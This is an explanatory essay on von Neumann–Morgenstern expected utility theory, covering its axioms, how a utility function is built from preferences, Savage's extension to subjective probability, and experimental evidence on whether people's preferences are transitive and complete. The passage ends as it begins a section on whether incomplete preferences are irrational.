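# Is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory the right ideal for human decisions?

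## What does von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory say, and how can it serve as an ideal?

Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theory is a mathematical theory of choice between gambles whose odds the chooser knows. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern presented it in 1944 as groundwork for their theory of games, and published the full proof of its central theorem in 1947. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy a few conditions, called axioms, then we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

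Many economists and philosophers treat the person described by the theorem as the ideal chooser, not just as a mathematical device. They think real people, who have limited time and knowledge, should come as close to her as they can. How good an ideal she is depends mostly on the axioms, especially the assumption that a person can rank everything she might choose in one consistent order.

### Lotteries and preferences

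A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability. A raffle ticket is a lottery, and so is an operation that nine patients in ten survive. A sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1. Mixing two lotteries gives another lottery. If L and M are lotteries and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)M is the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to M otherwise. Suppose L gives a prize with probability 0.6 and M gives the same prize with probability 0.2. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them gives the prize with probability 0.4, and the theory treats this two-stage gamble as the same as a single draw with a 0.4 chance. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists that assumption as a separate axiom, Reduction, but most presentations leave it implicit.

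The basic relation between lotteries is ≽, where L ≽ M means that the person judges L to be at least as good as M. She strictly prefers L to M (L ≻ M) when L ≽ M holds and M ≽ L does not. She is indifferent between them (L ∼ M) when both hold.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* distinguishes two views of what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, a preference is a choice or a disposition to choose. Most philosophers and decision theorists think instead that a preference is a judgement about which option is better, and that this judgement explains the choice. The difference matters because someone who faces two options always ends up with one of them, so she can hardly fail to have a preference on the first view, but she can easily lack one on the second if she hasn't judged how the options compare.

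### The four axioms

*Completeness* requires that, for any lotteries L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. In other words, the agent either prefers one lottery to the other or is indifferent between them. Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory that drops this requirement.

*Transitivity* says that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Completeness and transitivity together give an ordering, a single ranking of all lotteries with ties allowed.

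The *continuity* axiom requires that if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ M for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1. In other words, some gamble between the best and worst of the three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one. It follows that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. Death may seem to be an exception, because many people think no one would accept any chance of dying in return for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of death. This is good evidence about how people act, but it has less force against someone who replies that she never thought about the traffic and would have stayed on the pavement if she had.

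According to the *independence* axiom, for any lotteries L, M and N and any probability p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. For example, a person might have to choose between L and M before a coin toss, knowing that she will get her choice if the coin lands heads and N if it lands tails. Her choice makes a difference only if the coin lands heads, so if she prefers L to M, she should choose L here too. N can't make L better or worse, as one dish can with another, because she never gets both. The reasoning is attractive, but many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

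### The theorem and its converse

Take a finite set of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and all the lotteries over them. The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M),

where EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ), and p₁, …, pₙ are the probabilities that L gives to the outcomes.

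The converse, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, takes only a few lines to prove. The ranking is complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Continuity holds because, when EU(M) lies between EU(L) and EU(N), it is a weighted average of them, with weight p = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)) on EU(L). Independence holds because mixing L and M with N multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds (1 − p)EU(N) to each, which cannot change their order.

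A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they can be represented as maximizing expected utility, so a critic of expected utility has to say which axiom she rejects.

### Building a utility function

The harder half of the proof constructs the utilities, and an example with three holidays from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows nearly all of the method. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. To find Bangkok's utility, we offer her either Bangkok for certain or a gamble that gives her Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is 0.99 and Bangkok when p is 0.05, and somewhere in between she is indifferent. If that happens at 0.7 (the encyclopedia uses three quarters), Bangkok's utility is 0.7.

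These three numbers are enough to rank every lottery over the three holidays. Here are two raffles that she might find hard to compare by eye:

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-heavy raffle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| Bangkok-heavy raffle | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.66 |

She should prefer the Bangkok-heavy raffle by a small margin. She finds a Bangkok holiday exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Cardiff and a 0.3 chance of Amsterdam, so we can replace the Bangkok prize in each raffle with that gamble. The Cardiff-heavy raffle then gives Cardiff with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64, and the Bangkok-heavy raffle gives it with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. Amsterdam is the only other prize in both. So the expected utility of a lottery is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and the worst.

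Two travellers who rank the three cities in the same order can still choose different raffles, because the choice depends on their exact indifference points. If a second traveller is indifferent at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the Cardiff-heavy raffle scores 0.62 for her and the Bangkok-heavy raffle 0.58, so she makes the opposite choice from the first. The preferred raffle changes when the indifference point crosses two thirds.

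The easiest way to see what each axiom contributes is to remove it. Without completeness, the traveller might prefer the gamble whenever p is above 0.8, prefer Bangkok whenever p is below 0.5, and have no view in between. These preferences would not determine 0.7, or any other single number, as the utility of Bangkok.

Continuity guarantees that a switching point exists. Without it, a traveller might give up Bangkok for any chance of Cardiff, however slim. Bangkok's utility would then have to be greater than Amsterdam's zero but smaller than every positive number, and no real number is both.

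Independence lets us replace Bangkok inside a larger raffle with a gamble that is as good as Bangkok on its own. It also makes a 0.66 chance of Cardiff better than a 0.64 chance, because both gambles give a 0.64 chance of Cardiff and a 0.34 chance of Amsterdam, and differ only in the remaining 0.02, where one leads to Cardiff and the other to Amsterdam. For the same reason, there can be only one switching point. We need transitivity to conclude that the Bangkok-heavy raffle is better than the Cardiff-heavy one, because the argument compares them through a chain in which the Bangkok-heavy raffle is as good as the 0.66 gamble, which is better than the 0.64 gamble, which is as good as the Cardiff-heavy raffle.

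### Scale, zero point and money

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. Suppose someone starts with 5 for Cardiff and 1 for Amsterdam. Bangkok must still lie seven tenths of the way up, so it gets 3.8. Every new utility is 4 times the old one plus 1, just as a Fahrenheit temperature is 1.8 times the Celsius one plus 32. The raffles' expected utilities are now 3.56 and 3.64, in the same order as before. In general, if the expected value of u represents a person's preferences, so does the expected value of au + b for any positive a and any b, and this is true of no other function.

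Other ways of changing the numbers misrepresent some preferences between gambles, even if they keep the outcomes in order. Squaring the utilities gives Cardiff 1, Bangkok 0.49 and Amsterdam 0, so the order stays the same. But the Cardiff-heavy raffle now scores about 0.60 and the Bangkok-heavy one about 0.49, which reverses the traveller's preference. Her preferences determine only the ratios between differences in utility. They place Bangkok 0.7 of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, but whether Cardiff has "five times the utility" of Amsterdam depends on the scale somebody picked.

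Utility numbers do not support comparisons between people, for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that two travellers may have identical preferences over every lottery, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. Scaling both travellers' utilities from 0 to 1 makes them look alike but doesn't show who would gain more from the trip.

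Expected utility is also different from expected money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of £1,000 and otherwise nothing. The lottery pays £200 on average, but a cautious person can prefer £100 for certain without violating the theory. If her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1,000, the lottery's expected utility is 0.8, which is less than the utility of the certain £100. Economists describe much ordinary caution this way, with a utility function that rises more slowly as the sums get larger.

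### What "well-ordered preferences" means

The theory requires a person's preferences to form a complete and transitive ordering. People often say it requires "well-ordered preferences", which is right if this is what they mean. In mathematics, however, a well-ordering must meet a much stronger condition, that every non-empty subset has a first element. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-ordered by size, but the positive fractions are not, because for any positive fraction there is a smaller one.

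The theory rules out a well-ordering in this sense for anyone who prefers one outcome to another. For example, suppose the traveller can choose any gamble that gives her Cardiff with some probability below 1 and Amsterdam otherwise. She can compare any two of these gambles, because the one with the higher chance of Cardiff is better. Yet none of them is best, because there is always another with a slightly higher chance of Cardiff.

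So a perfect ranking does not guarantee a best choice unless the menu is finite. With a finite menu, she can go through the options one at a time, keeping the better of each pair, and the one she ends with is at least as good as all the rest. The statistician Savage proved this in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), then asked the reader to choose any yearly income that was definitely less than $100,000. If money comes in whole pennies, the best choice is $99,999.99, but if money can be divided without limit, no choice is best because a higher income is always available. Savage blamed such cases on infinite menus set up without enough "mathematical tact", and for practical purposes this seems fair, since real menus are finite. As a matter of logic, though, the axioms guarantee only that she can rank the options, not that one of them is best.

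### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows what follows if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, but it gives no reason to satisfy them. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* calls theorems of this kind the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational people maximise expected utility, because they derive it from minimal and plausible constraints. The argument is only as good as those constraints. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes, someone who wants to complete it has to explain why rational preferences should be transitive, complete and so on. A common answer is that people who violate the axioms can end up, after a series of choices, with something worse than they could have had, but this argument relies on further premises.

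If the traveller's preferences fit the axioms, an observer can describe her *as if* she were maximising expected utility, even if she has never heard of utility or calculated it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) contrasts this modest claim with a bolder one, that people really have degrees of belief and desire which produce their preferences in the way the formula describes. The theorem supports only the modest claim, so it does not show what goes on in a person's head.

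Utility in this sense is based entirely on a person's preferences, not on their welfare. The word can mislead because economists took it from philosophers who meant something like happiness by it, and it still suggests that meaning. If a father would give up his own comfort for his daughter's education, his utility function ranks her education above his comfort, whatever that does to his happiness. If a woman prefers cigarettes to health, her utility function ranks cigarettes higher. The conclusion that people are better off when they maximise expected utility therefore needs an extra premise connecting what they prefer with what is good for them.

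### Where the probabilities come from

So far, the odds in every lottery have been given. This is rare outside casinos and raffles. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather records, but she cannot determine the chance of a storm on Thursday from them alone, so she has to rely on her own opinion.

Savage extended the theory to such cases. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to look at it first, or throw it away. There are two possible states of the world (good egg, rotten egg), and each act has a consequence in each state, from a six-egg omelette to no omelette and five good eggs wasted. Savage defines an act as such an assignment of consequences to states, and the set-up includes no probabilities.

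In Savage's theory, the probabilities come from a person's preferences. If she strictly prefers winning a prize when a coin lands heads to winning the same prize when it lands tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. Savage used such preferences to define "more likely than", and added axioms to keep the definition consistent. One of them ensures that changing the size of the prize does not change which event she would rather bet on. Another, the sure-thing principle, plays the role of the independence axiom. It says that when two acts have the same consequence in some states, she can ignore those states in comparing them. From these and a few more technical conditions, he derived a single probability function for her beliefs and a utility function, again unique up to scale and zero point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the proof first derives the probabilities,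 then shows that they turn every act into a lottery, and finally applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Savage's first axiom is the familiar requirement that preferences form a complete and transitive ranking, but the ranking must now include every assignment of consequences to states, possible or not. With two states and six consequences, there are 36 assignments, and the cook can perform three of them. One of the other 33 leads to a six-egg omelette whether the egg is good or rotten.

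### Describing, judging and advising

Whether the axioms look reasonable depends on what we use them for. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, Bell, Raiffa and Tversky distinguish three uses. A descriptive theory covers how people actually choose, and a normative theory covers how an idealised rational person would choose. Prescriptive work tries to help actual people choose better while respecting what they care about.

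Savage, in *Psychological Probabilities*, reports that von Neumann himself often called the theory's psychological assumptions "quite naive", so one should expect it to fail as a description of behaviour in many settings. It did fail in many of them, and few specialists now defend it as an accurate description, but it still has wide support as a norm.

Savage was mainly interested in his axioms as a norm. He compared them to logic, which describes people's actual beliefs poorly but helps them find contradictions in those beliefs. He wrote that he wanted the axioms "to police my own decisions for consistency". When he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt the same discomfort as when he noticed a logical contradiction, and on reflection he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences. He acknowledged that he could only report this reaction, and could not refute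 someone who sees the conflict and still prefers to follow her own taste.

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that evidence about behaviour bears on the norm. In his view, Savage's argument for the norm relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted, so defenders cannot simply dismiss people's violations as human error. This seems right at least where the argument appeals, as Savage's does, to what people find on reflection.

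Prescriptive use is different again, as an example from Bell and colleagues shows. A patient, Ms Jones, must choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Of 100 patients who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 20 more die within the first year, 32 die between the first year and the fifth, and 38 live longer than five years. With treatment B the figures are 0, 21, 53 and 26. She cannot decide, so her adviser asks her to picture an urn with 100 balls, each marked with her fate under A and her fate under B. The balls can be marked so that 78 of them show the same fate under both treatments. By independence, these balls make no difference to the choice, so he removes them.

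Of the 22 remaining balls, 10 mean death during treatment and 12 mean more than five years of life if she chooses treatment A. If she chooses treatment B, one ball means death within the first year and 21 mean between one and five years of life. The adviser simplifies the choice by making A slightly worse and B slightly better, then asks whether she would give up a certain one to five years for an even chance of dying during treatment or living more than five years. She would, and since she prefers A even after these changes, she should choose treatment A without them.

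Three principles have taken Ms Jones from a question she could answer to one she could not. But she may object, and ask whether she would find out afterwards what the ball showed about the treatment she turned down. If that knowledge would torment her, discarding the 78 balls may have left out something she cares about. Bell and colleagues do not think the adviser can dismiss this concern. They also doubt that he has uncovered a preference she already had. In their view, orderly utility functions do not really exist in people's minds, though it may sometimes help to construct one. A good adviser should therefore check whether an equally ingenious series of questions would have led Ms Jones to treatment B.

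### The theory as a target

The view that people should approximate the theory combines the norm with the advice. Fischhoff (2010), in *Judgment and decision making*, describes prescriptive work as bridging the gap between the normative ideal and what people do, which assumes that moving towards the ideal improves decisions. Nobody supposes that people can reach it. Savage saw that his own theory, taken to the limit, would have a person survey every possible policy for the rest of her life and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He thought they have to isolate a small, manageable problem and apply the theory to that, and he left how to isolate it to judgement and experience.

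People can approximate the ideal without calculating expected utilities. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* points out that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and is not itself a procedure. A shopper with a good rule of thumb may choose the option that a perfect maximiser would have chosen, while one who calculates carefully from bad estimates may not.

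The axioms don't determine which perfect maximiser a person should become, because countless utility functions are consistent with them. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Reversing any one of these preferences makes her ranking transitive, so there are three equally small repairs, each with a different city on top. The axioms provide no basis for choosing among them, so something else about her has to settle which repair is an improvement.

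If we reverse every preference of a perfect maximiser, we get another perfect maximiser, with −u in place of u, who satisfies all four axioms while pursuing whatever the original most wanted to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the general puzzle that there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and surely not all of them amount to pursuing one's true ends. Anyone who holds up the theory as a target for real people must therefore assume, in addition to the axioms, that each person has a particular utility function that captures what she cares about, that one can measure how far her choices fall short of it, and that she does better by her own standards when she reduces that shortfall, even if she never eliminates it.

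## Do people's choices reveal a complete and transitive ranking?

If a person ranks all her options in one consistent order, she should never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best-known evidence that people sometimes have such preferences is in the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered subjects five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Subjects saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles seemed to have nearly the same odds, and many subjects chose the one with the larger prize. The difference in odds between the first gamble and the fifth was obvious, and some of the same people chose the fifth, although they preferred each gamble to the next one in the series.

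People don't always choose the same way twice, so Tversky presented each pair many times and treated a subject as preferring the gamble she chose more often. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober criticise this step in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). Suppose a person's ranking of A, B and C is always transitive but changes over time. A third of the time it is A, B, C, a third of the time B, C, A, and a third of the time C, A, B. She will then choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Tversky's measure would classify her preferences as cyclic, even though her ranking was transitive every time she chose.

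Regenwetter and his colleagues therefore used a more lenient test. A single ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences that make up a cycle. So if a person's rankings are always transitive, the rates at which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 2. They found that, by this standard, the data from many studies designed to produce cycles are consistent with transitive preferences. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, mention another re-analysis of Tversky's data, which ignores choices that a subject made only rarely. With certain cut-offs for "rarely", more than half of the choice patterns are transitive.

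These results weaken the case for cyclic preferences, but they support von Neumann–Morgenstern theory less than they may seem to, because in that theory each person has a single ranking. Someone who moves between three rankings has at least three utility functions, and her choices don't show which one she should maximise.

Another kind of circle appears when people both choose between bets and price them. Suppose one bet gives a 90 per cent chance of $10 and another a 10 per cent chance of $80. Many people choose the safe bet from a pair like this but ask a higher price for the long shot, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. If a woman chooses the safe bet but would sell it for $7 and the long shot for $9, she seems to prefer the safe bet to the long shot and the long shot to $7, yet to be indifferent between $7 and the safe bet.

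This is a true cycle only if her prices measure what the bets are worth to her. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, concluded that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. If so, her preferences may be transitive, but the ranking an observer finds depends on whether he asks her to choose between the bets or to price them.

### Fifty choices among three assets

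Most experiments on expected utility assume ordering and look for failures of independence. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Allais*, tested all the axioms together. According to their 2025 working paper, 168 students at Berkeley and UCLA each made 50 choices. In each round, a student divided a budget among three assets by clicking on a graph. She knew that the three were equally likely to pay out, that only one would, and that it would pay one token for every unit she held. Prices changed at random between rounds, and at the end the computer picked one round and paid her for it.

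Such choices can contradict each other, and an observer can detect this without knowing the student's tastes. Suppose the assets are red, blue and green, and she has 60 to spend. In one round the prices are 1, 2 and 2, and she buys 10 red, 20 blue and 5 green. In another, the prices are 2, 1 and 2, and she buys 20 red, 10 blue and 5 green. Each time, the portfolio she bought in the other round would have cost only 50. She has therefore violated the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which says that if she chooses x when she can afford y, she must not choose y in another round when x costs less than her budget.

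The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends the rule to chains of choices. In the following invented example, she has 60 to spend in each round and the amounts are in the order red, blue, green:

| Prices | Portfolio she buys | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | A: 15, 0, 15 | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| 3, 1, 2 | B: 15, 15, 0 | 75 | 60 | 45 |
| 2, 3, 1 | C: 0, 15, 15 | 45 | 75 | 60 |

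She buys A when B is cheaper, B when C is cheaper, and C when A is cheaper. No two of these choices contradict each other, because she couldn't afford A when she bought B, B when she bought C, or C when she bought A. The choices therefore satisfy the weak axiom, but they form a cycle, which violates the generalised one. This cannot happen with only two assets, because every cycle then includes two choices that contradict each other. Dembo and colleagues added a third asset to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

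The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices of this kind satisfy the generalised axiom if and only if they all fit some continuous utility function that increases with the amount of each asset. We can therefore use the axiom to test whether a student could be following a single ranking.

Breaking it by a penny is very different from choosing at random, so the researchers also measured how badly each student failed. The *critical cost-efficiency index* is the largest fraction to which one can shrink every budget so that the contradictions disappear. In the red and blue example, the rejected portfolio cost 50 out of 60, so the index is 50/60, or about 0.83. One can read this as the student wasting up to 17 per cent of her money through inconsistency. In the example with three portfolios, the index is 0.75.

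Dembo and colleagues also calculated the index for two stricter standards. The strictest is expected utility itself. The other adds monotonicity, the requirement to prefer better odds of better prizes. The student who bought 20 blue and 10 red when blue cost twice as much as red violated monotonicity in that one round. The assets were equally likely to pay, so by swapping the two amounts she could have had the same chances of the same prizes for less money. The utility function of a person who just likes blue could still fit her choice, but no function that depends only on prizes and their odds could.

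| The choices fit | Perfectly | With an index above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| some increasing utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| one that also respects monotonicity | 0% | 28.0% |
| expected utility | 0% | 16.1% |

For 85.1 per cent of the students, the gap between a perfect score and the monotonicity score was larger than the further drop to the expected-utility score, so failures of ordering or monotonicity outweighed failures of independence. The many rival theories that keep ordering and monotonicity and relax only independence can explain only the smaller gap.

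However, the 85.1 per cent figure combines ordering and monotonicity, and monotonicity seems to account for more of it. The median score was 0.968 for fitting any increasing utility function, 0.898 once monotonicity was required, and 0.874 for expected utility. So a typical student's choices came within about 3 per cent of her budget of fitting a single ranking, but often not a ranking that someone who cared only about money and odds would have.

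### Cycles, gaps or slips

Some theories allow a person to compare any two options and yet prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best known is regret theory, in which the value of an option can depend on what the person gave up for it. Dembo and colleagues argue that no such theory can fit their data. A student who can compare every pair of portfolios, and always buys one at least as good as everything else she can afford, will never violate the weak axiom. If she buys x when she could have bought y, x must be at least as good as y. If she buys y when x would have left her with money to spare, y must be better than x, because she could have had x and a little more. These can't both be true, whatever she thinks of other portfolios.

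Every student who broke the generalised axiom also broke the weak one, meaning that two of their choices directly contradicted each other. The median student had 4 such contradictions. Only 23 students had any cycles that did not contain one.

Incomplete preferences could produce this pattern. A student who cannot rank x and y might take x in one round and y in another without going against any preference she has. But a student with a transitive ranking or cyclic preferences could also produce it by sometimes clicking in the wrong place. Strictly speaking, then, the violations rule out only cyclic preferences that a student follows without error.

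A better reason to doubt the cyclic theories is that they explain the choices hardly any better, even when we allow for error. Dembo and colleagues calculated how much they had to shrink each student's budgets to remove only the direct contradictions, and how much to remove all the cycles as well. The two figures were the same for all but 4 of the 168 students.

To test whether random error could explain the larger result, that failures of independence are small, the researchers simulated choosers who picked at random, subject only to reaching a given monotonicity score. Among real students who scored above 0.95, 65.5 per cent had a larger gap for ordering and monotonicity than for independence, compared with only 4.2 per cent of simulated choosers with similar scores. The students were thus much closer to expected utility than random choosers with similar monotonicity scores. The students'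 scores also changed little when the researchers used random halves of their choices, which suggests that the inconsistencies did not come from a few careless rounds.

This doesn't rule out a different kind of error. Someone who tries to maximise expected utility but often narrowly misses the best portfolio would violate ordering and monotonicity whenever she slipped, and requiring independence as well would add little to her measured failures. The data roughly fit this pattern. If most of the students chose this way, the experiment is weaker evidence against expected utility than its headline figures suggest, because the students had orderly preferences but made mistakes in acting on them.

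The main result holds in other data, with one exception. In experiments with two equally likely assets, failures of ordering and monotonicity were significantly larger than failures of independence for 88.9 per cent of 956 subjects. The two kinds of failure were about equally large in a group of 46 subjects who faced two assets with unequal odds, although Dembo and colleagues consider that design less suitable for the comparison.

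*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) examined an experiment with 154 subjects that differed from the other only in that subjects didn't know all the odds. They knew that one asset had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. The choices of 20 subjects, or 13.0 per cent, fitted some utility function perfectly. The scores for ordering and for expected utility had much the same distribution as with known odds, even though having to form their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory, might have made subjects less consistent.

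Other theories had more scope to explain these choices, because a subject who avoids the two assets with unknown odds may have a perfectly consistent ranking that no single set of probabilities can explain. Under expected utility, 28.6 per cent of subjects scored above 0.9. The share rose to 50.0 per cent when the researchers scored each subject on the better-fitting of two looser models, one that allows for such caution and one that keeps a single set of probabilities but drops the expected-utility formula.

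### Letting people answer "I don't know"

The subjects in all these experiments had to choose, and *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes that this can make incomplete preferences look cyclic. Suppose a traveller prefers a trip to Bangkok with £50 in spending money to the same trip without it, but can't rank either against a trip to Cardiff. If she has to choose, she may pick Bangkok without the £50 over Cardiff one day, and Cardiff over Bangkok with the £50 the next. Both choices are arbitrary, but together with her preference for the extra £50 they form a cycle.

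In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 Americans recruited online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. For each pair, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

An honest "I don't know" is hard to reward. If the experimenter responds to it by picking a gamble at random, people who enjoy leaving things to chance will give that answer too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings and choose a gamble for them in a question they had not seen. The algorithm would ignore any question they answered with "I don't know", so subjects had a reason to rank the pairs they could rank and answer "I don't know" to the others.

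Thirty-nine per cent of subjects gave that answer at least once, but they gave it for an average of only 3.3 pairs out of 50. Across all subjects, it was given in about 3 per cent of comparisons.

Several checks suggest that people who answered "I don't know" did not mean that they were indifferent. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked subjects to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. In a further experiment with 200 people, they hid some of the prizes. When two gambles shared a $14 prize but had different unknown amounts as the other prize, 36 per cent said they didn't know. When the unknown amount was the same in both, 3 per cent gave that answer. People also tended to call gambles equal when the prizes were similar, and to say they couldn't rank them when the prizes were far apart.

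Uncertainty about the word of the day explains little of the failure to rank gambles. Of the subjects who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent failed to rank some pair, compared with 43 per cent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds, 37 per cent failed to do so. Most people who could not rank two gambles seem to have been unsure how much risk they wanted to take, which better information about the odds would not settle.

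The subjects also compared the same pairs without the option of calling them equal or saying that they didn't know. 4.0 per cent of their choices then violated transitivity. With those options the rate was 1.7 per cent, or 3.3 per cent counting cycles that involve a tie. So forced choice creates some of the inconsistency that experimenters find, though probably not most of it.

Nielsen and Rigotti also report a much higher figure for incompleteness. Subjects who had stated a strict preference for one gamble chose the other 14 per cent of the time when they had to choose. If each of these switches reveals a preference that was never settled, 98 per cent of subjects have incomplete preferences. This reading has some support, because the switches were most frequent for the pairs that other subjects said they couldn't rank.

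But the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence that almost everyone has gaps in her preferences, because one switch is enough to be counted. A person who slips at random once in twenty choices has about a 90 per cent chance of at least one switch in 45 pairs. These subjects slipped even when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, stating a preference for it only 89 per cent of the time. Someone with a complete ranking would also slip more, and feel more doubt, when she valued two gambles almost equally. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't separate unsettled preferences from choices that vary at random.

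A more demanding way to tell incompleteness from indifference is to improve one option slightly. If a person is indifferent between a gamble and £10, she should take £10.50 over the gamble, because any gain breaks a tie. If she remains undecided at £10.50, £11 and £12, she was not indifferent at £10. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which subjects compared an option with a list of increasingly better alternatives and could ask for a random draw on any line. Between half and three quarters of them did so on several lines in a row.

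Wanting a random draw is not quite the same as being unable to decide, however. Cettolin and Riedl looked at this problem in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), using prospects with unknown odds. About half of their participants chose in a way that conflicts with complete preferences, provided that those preferences also satisfy certainty independence, which is the independence axiom limited to mixing with a sure outcome. Cettolin and Riedl report that neither mistakes nor intransitive indifference explains the pattern. (Indifference is intransitive when, say, a person can't taste the difference one grain of sugar makes but can taste a spoonful.)

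The result could reflect a failure of either completeness or certainty independence, because someone with a complete ranking may like to hedge. Cettolin and Riedl ran a second experiment to separate these explanations. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, some people chose randomly because their preferences were incomplete, and others because they liked randomising. So at most half of the participants revealed incomplete preferences in this way.

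Other methods give very different figures. In the studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10 per cent of subjects showed indecision when the experimenter would choose for them, 35 per cent paid a small fee to postpone a choice between headsets, and 87 per cent marked at least one line of a price list as "not sure". Incomplete preferences seem fairly well established, but nobody has a good estimate of how common they are.

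Incomplete preferences are also hard to test for from choices alone. Ribeiro (2025), presenting joint work with Daniel Cajueiro in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports that checking whether choices fit a consistent ranking becomes computationally hard when the ranking is allowed to have gaps.

### Consistency with practice

People may look inconsistent in these experiments because the task is new to them. Dohmen and Gerasimou had 308 subjects in Britain and Germany choose from the same 15 menus five times, with no feedback in between. Each menu contained two to four lotteries, with prizes of up to £24 or €24. Subjects could answer "I'm not choosing now", but if the computer later picked that menu for payment, they had to choose then and lost 50 pence or cents.

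By the last round, 57.5 per cent of subjects made choices that fitted a strict ranking perfectly, and 40 per cent made choices that fitted expected utility, both nearly double the first-round figures. Violations of transitivity, monotonicity and independence became less common. Few subjects put off a choice, and those who did mostly did so when the menu had complicated lotteries or no clearly best one. When Dohmen and Gerasimou treated switching between two lotteries as a sign of indifference, about a quarter of subjects made choices that fitted a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and about a fifth made choices that fitted expected utility.

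This is the best evidence that many people can meet the theory's requirements, at least for small sums and stated odds. It doesn't conflict with the 16.1 per cent in *Ever since Allais*, because perfect consistency is much easier over 15 short menus than over 50 budgets that people can divide in thousands of ways.

It is less clear what the subjects learned. They had no new information about the lotteries, so those who improved may have worked out what they had wanted all along. But the subjects also decided faster over time, so some may have just adopted a simple rule. A subject who decides in the third round to always take the lottery with the smallest chance of winning nothing will have a nearly perfect ranking by the fifth, even if she cares more about the size of the prizes.

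## Is it irrational to be unable to rank two options?

Completeness could still be a good ideal even if nobody managed to rank every pair of options, but von Neumann and Morgenstern were not convinced. In 1944 they wrote that it was "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid, even as an idealisation, was "appropriate or even convenient". *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern asked the reader to accept only "for the moment" that a person has "a clear intuition of preference" between any two events.

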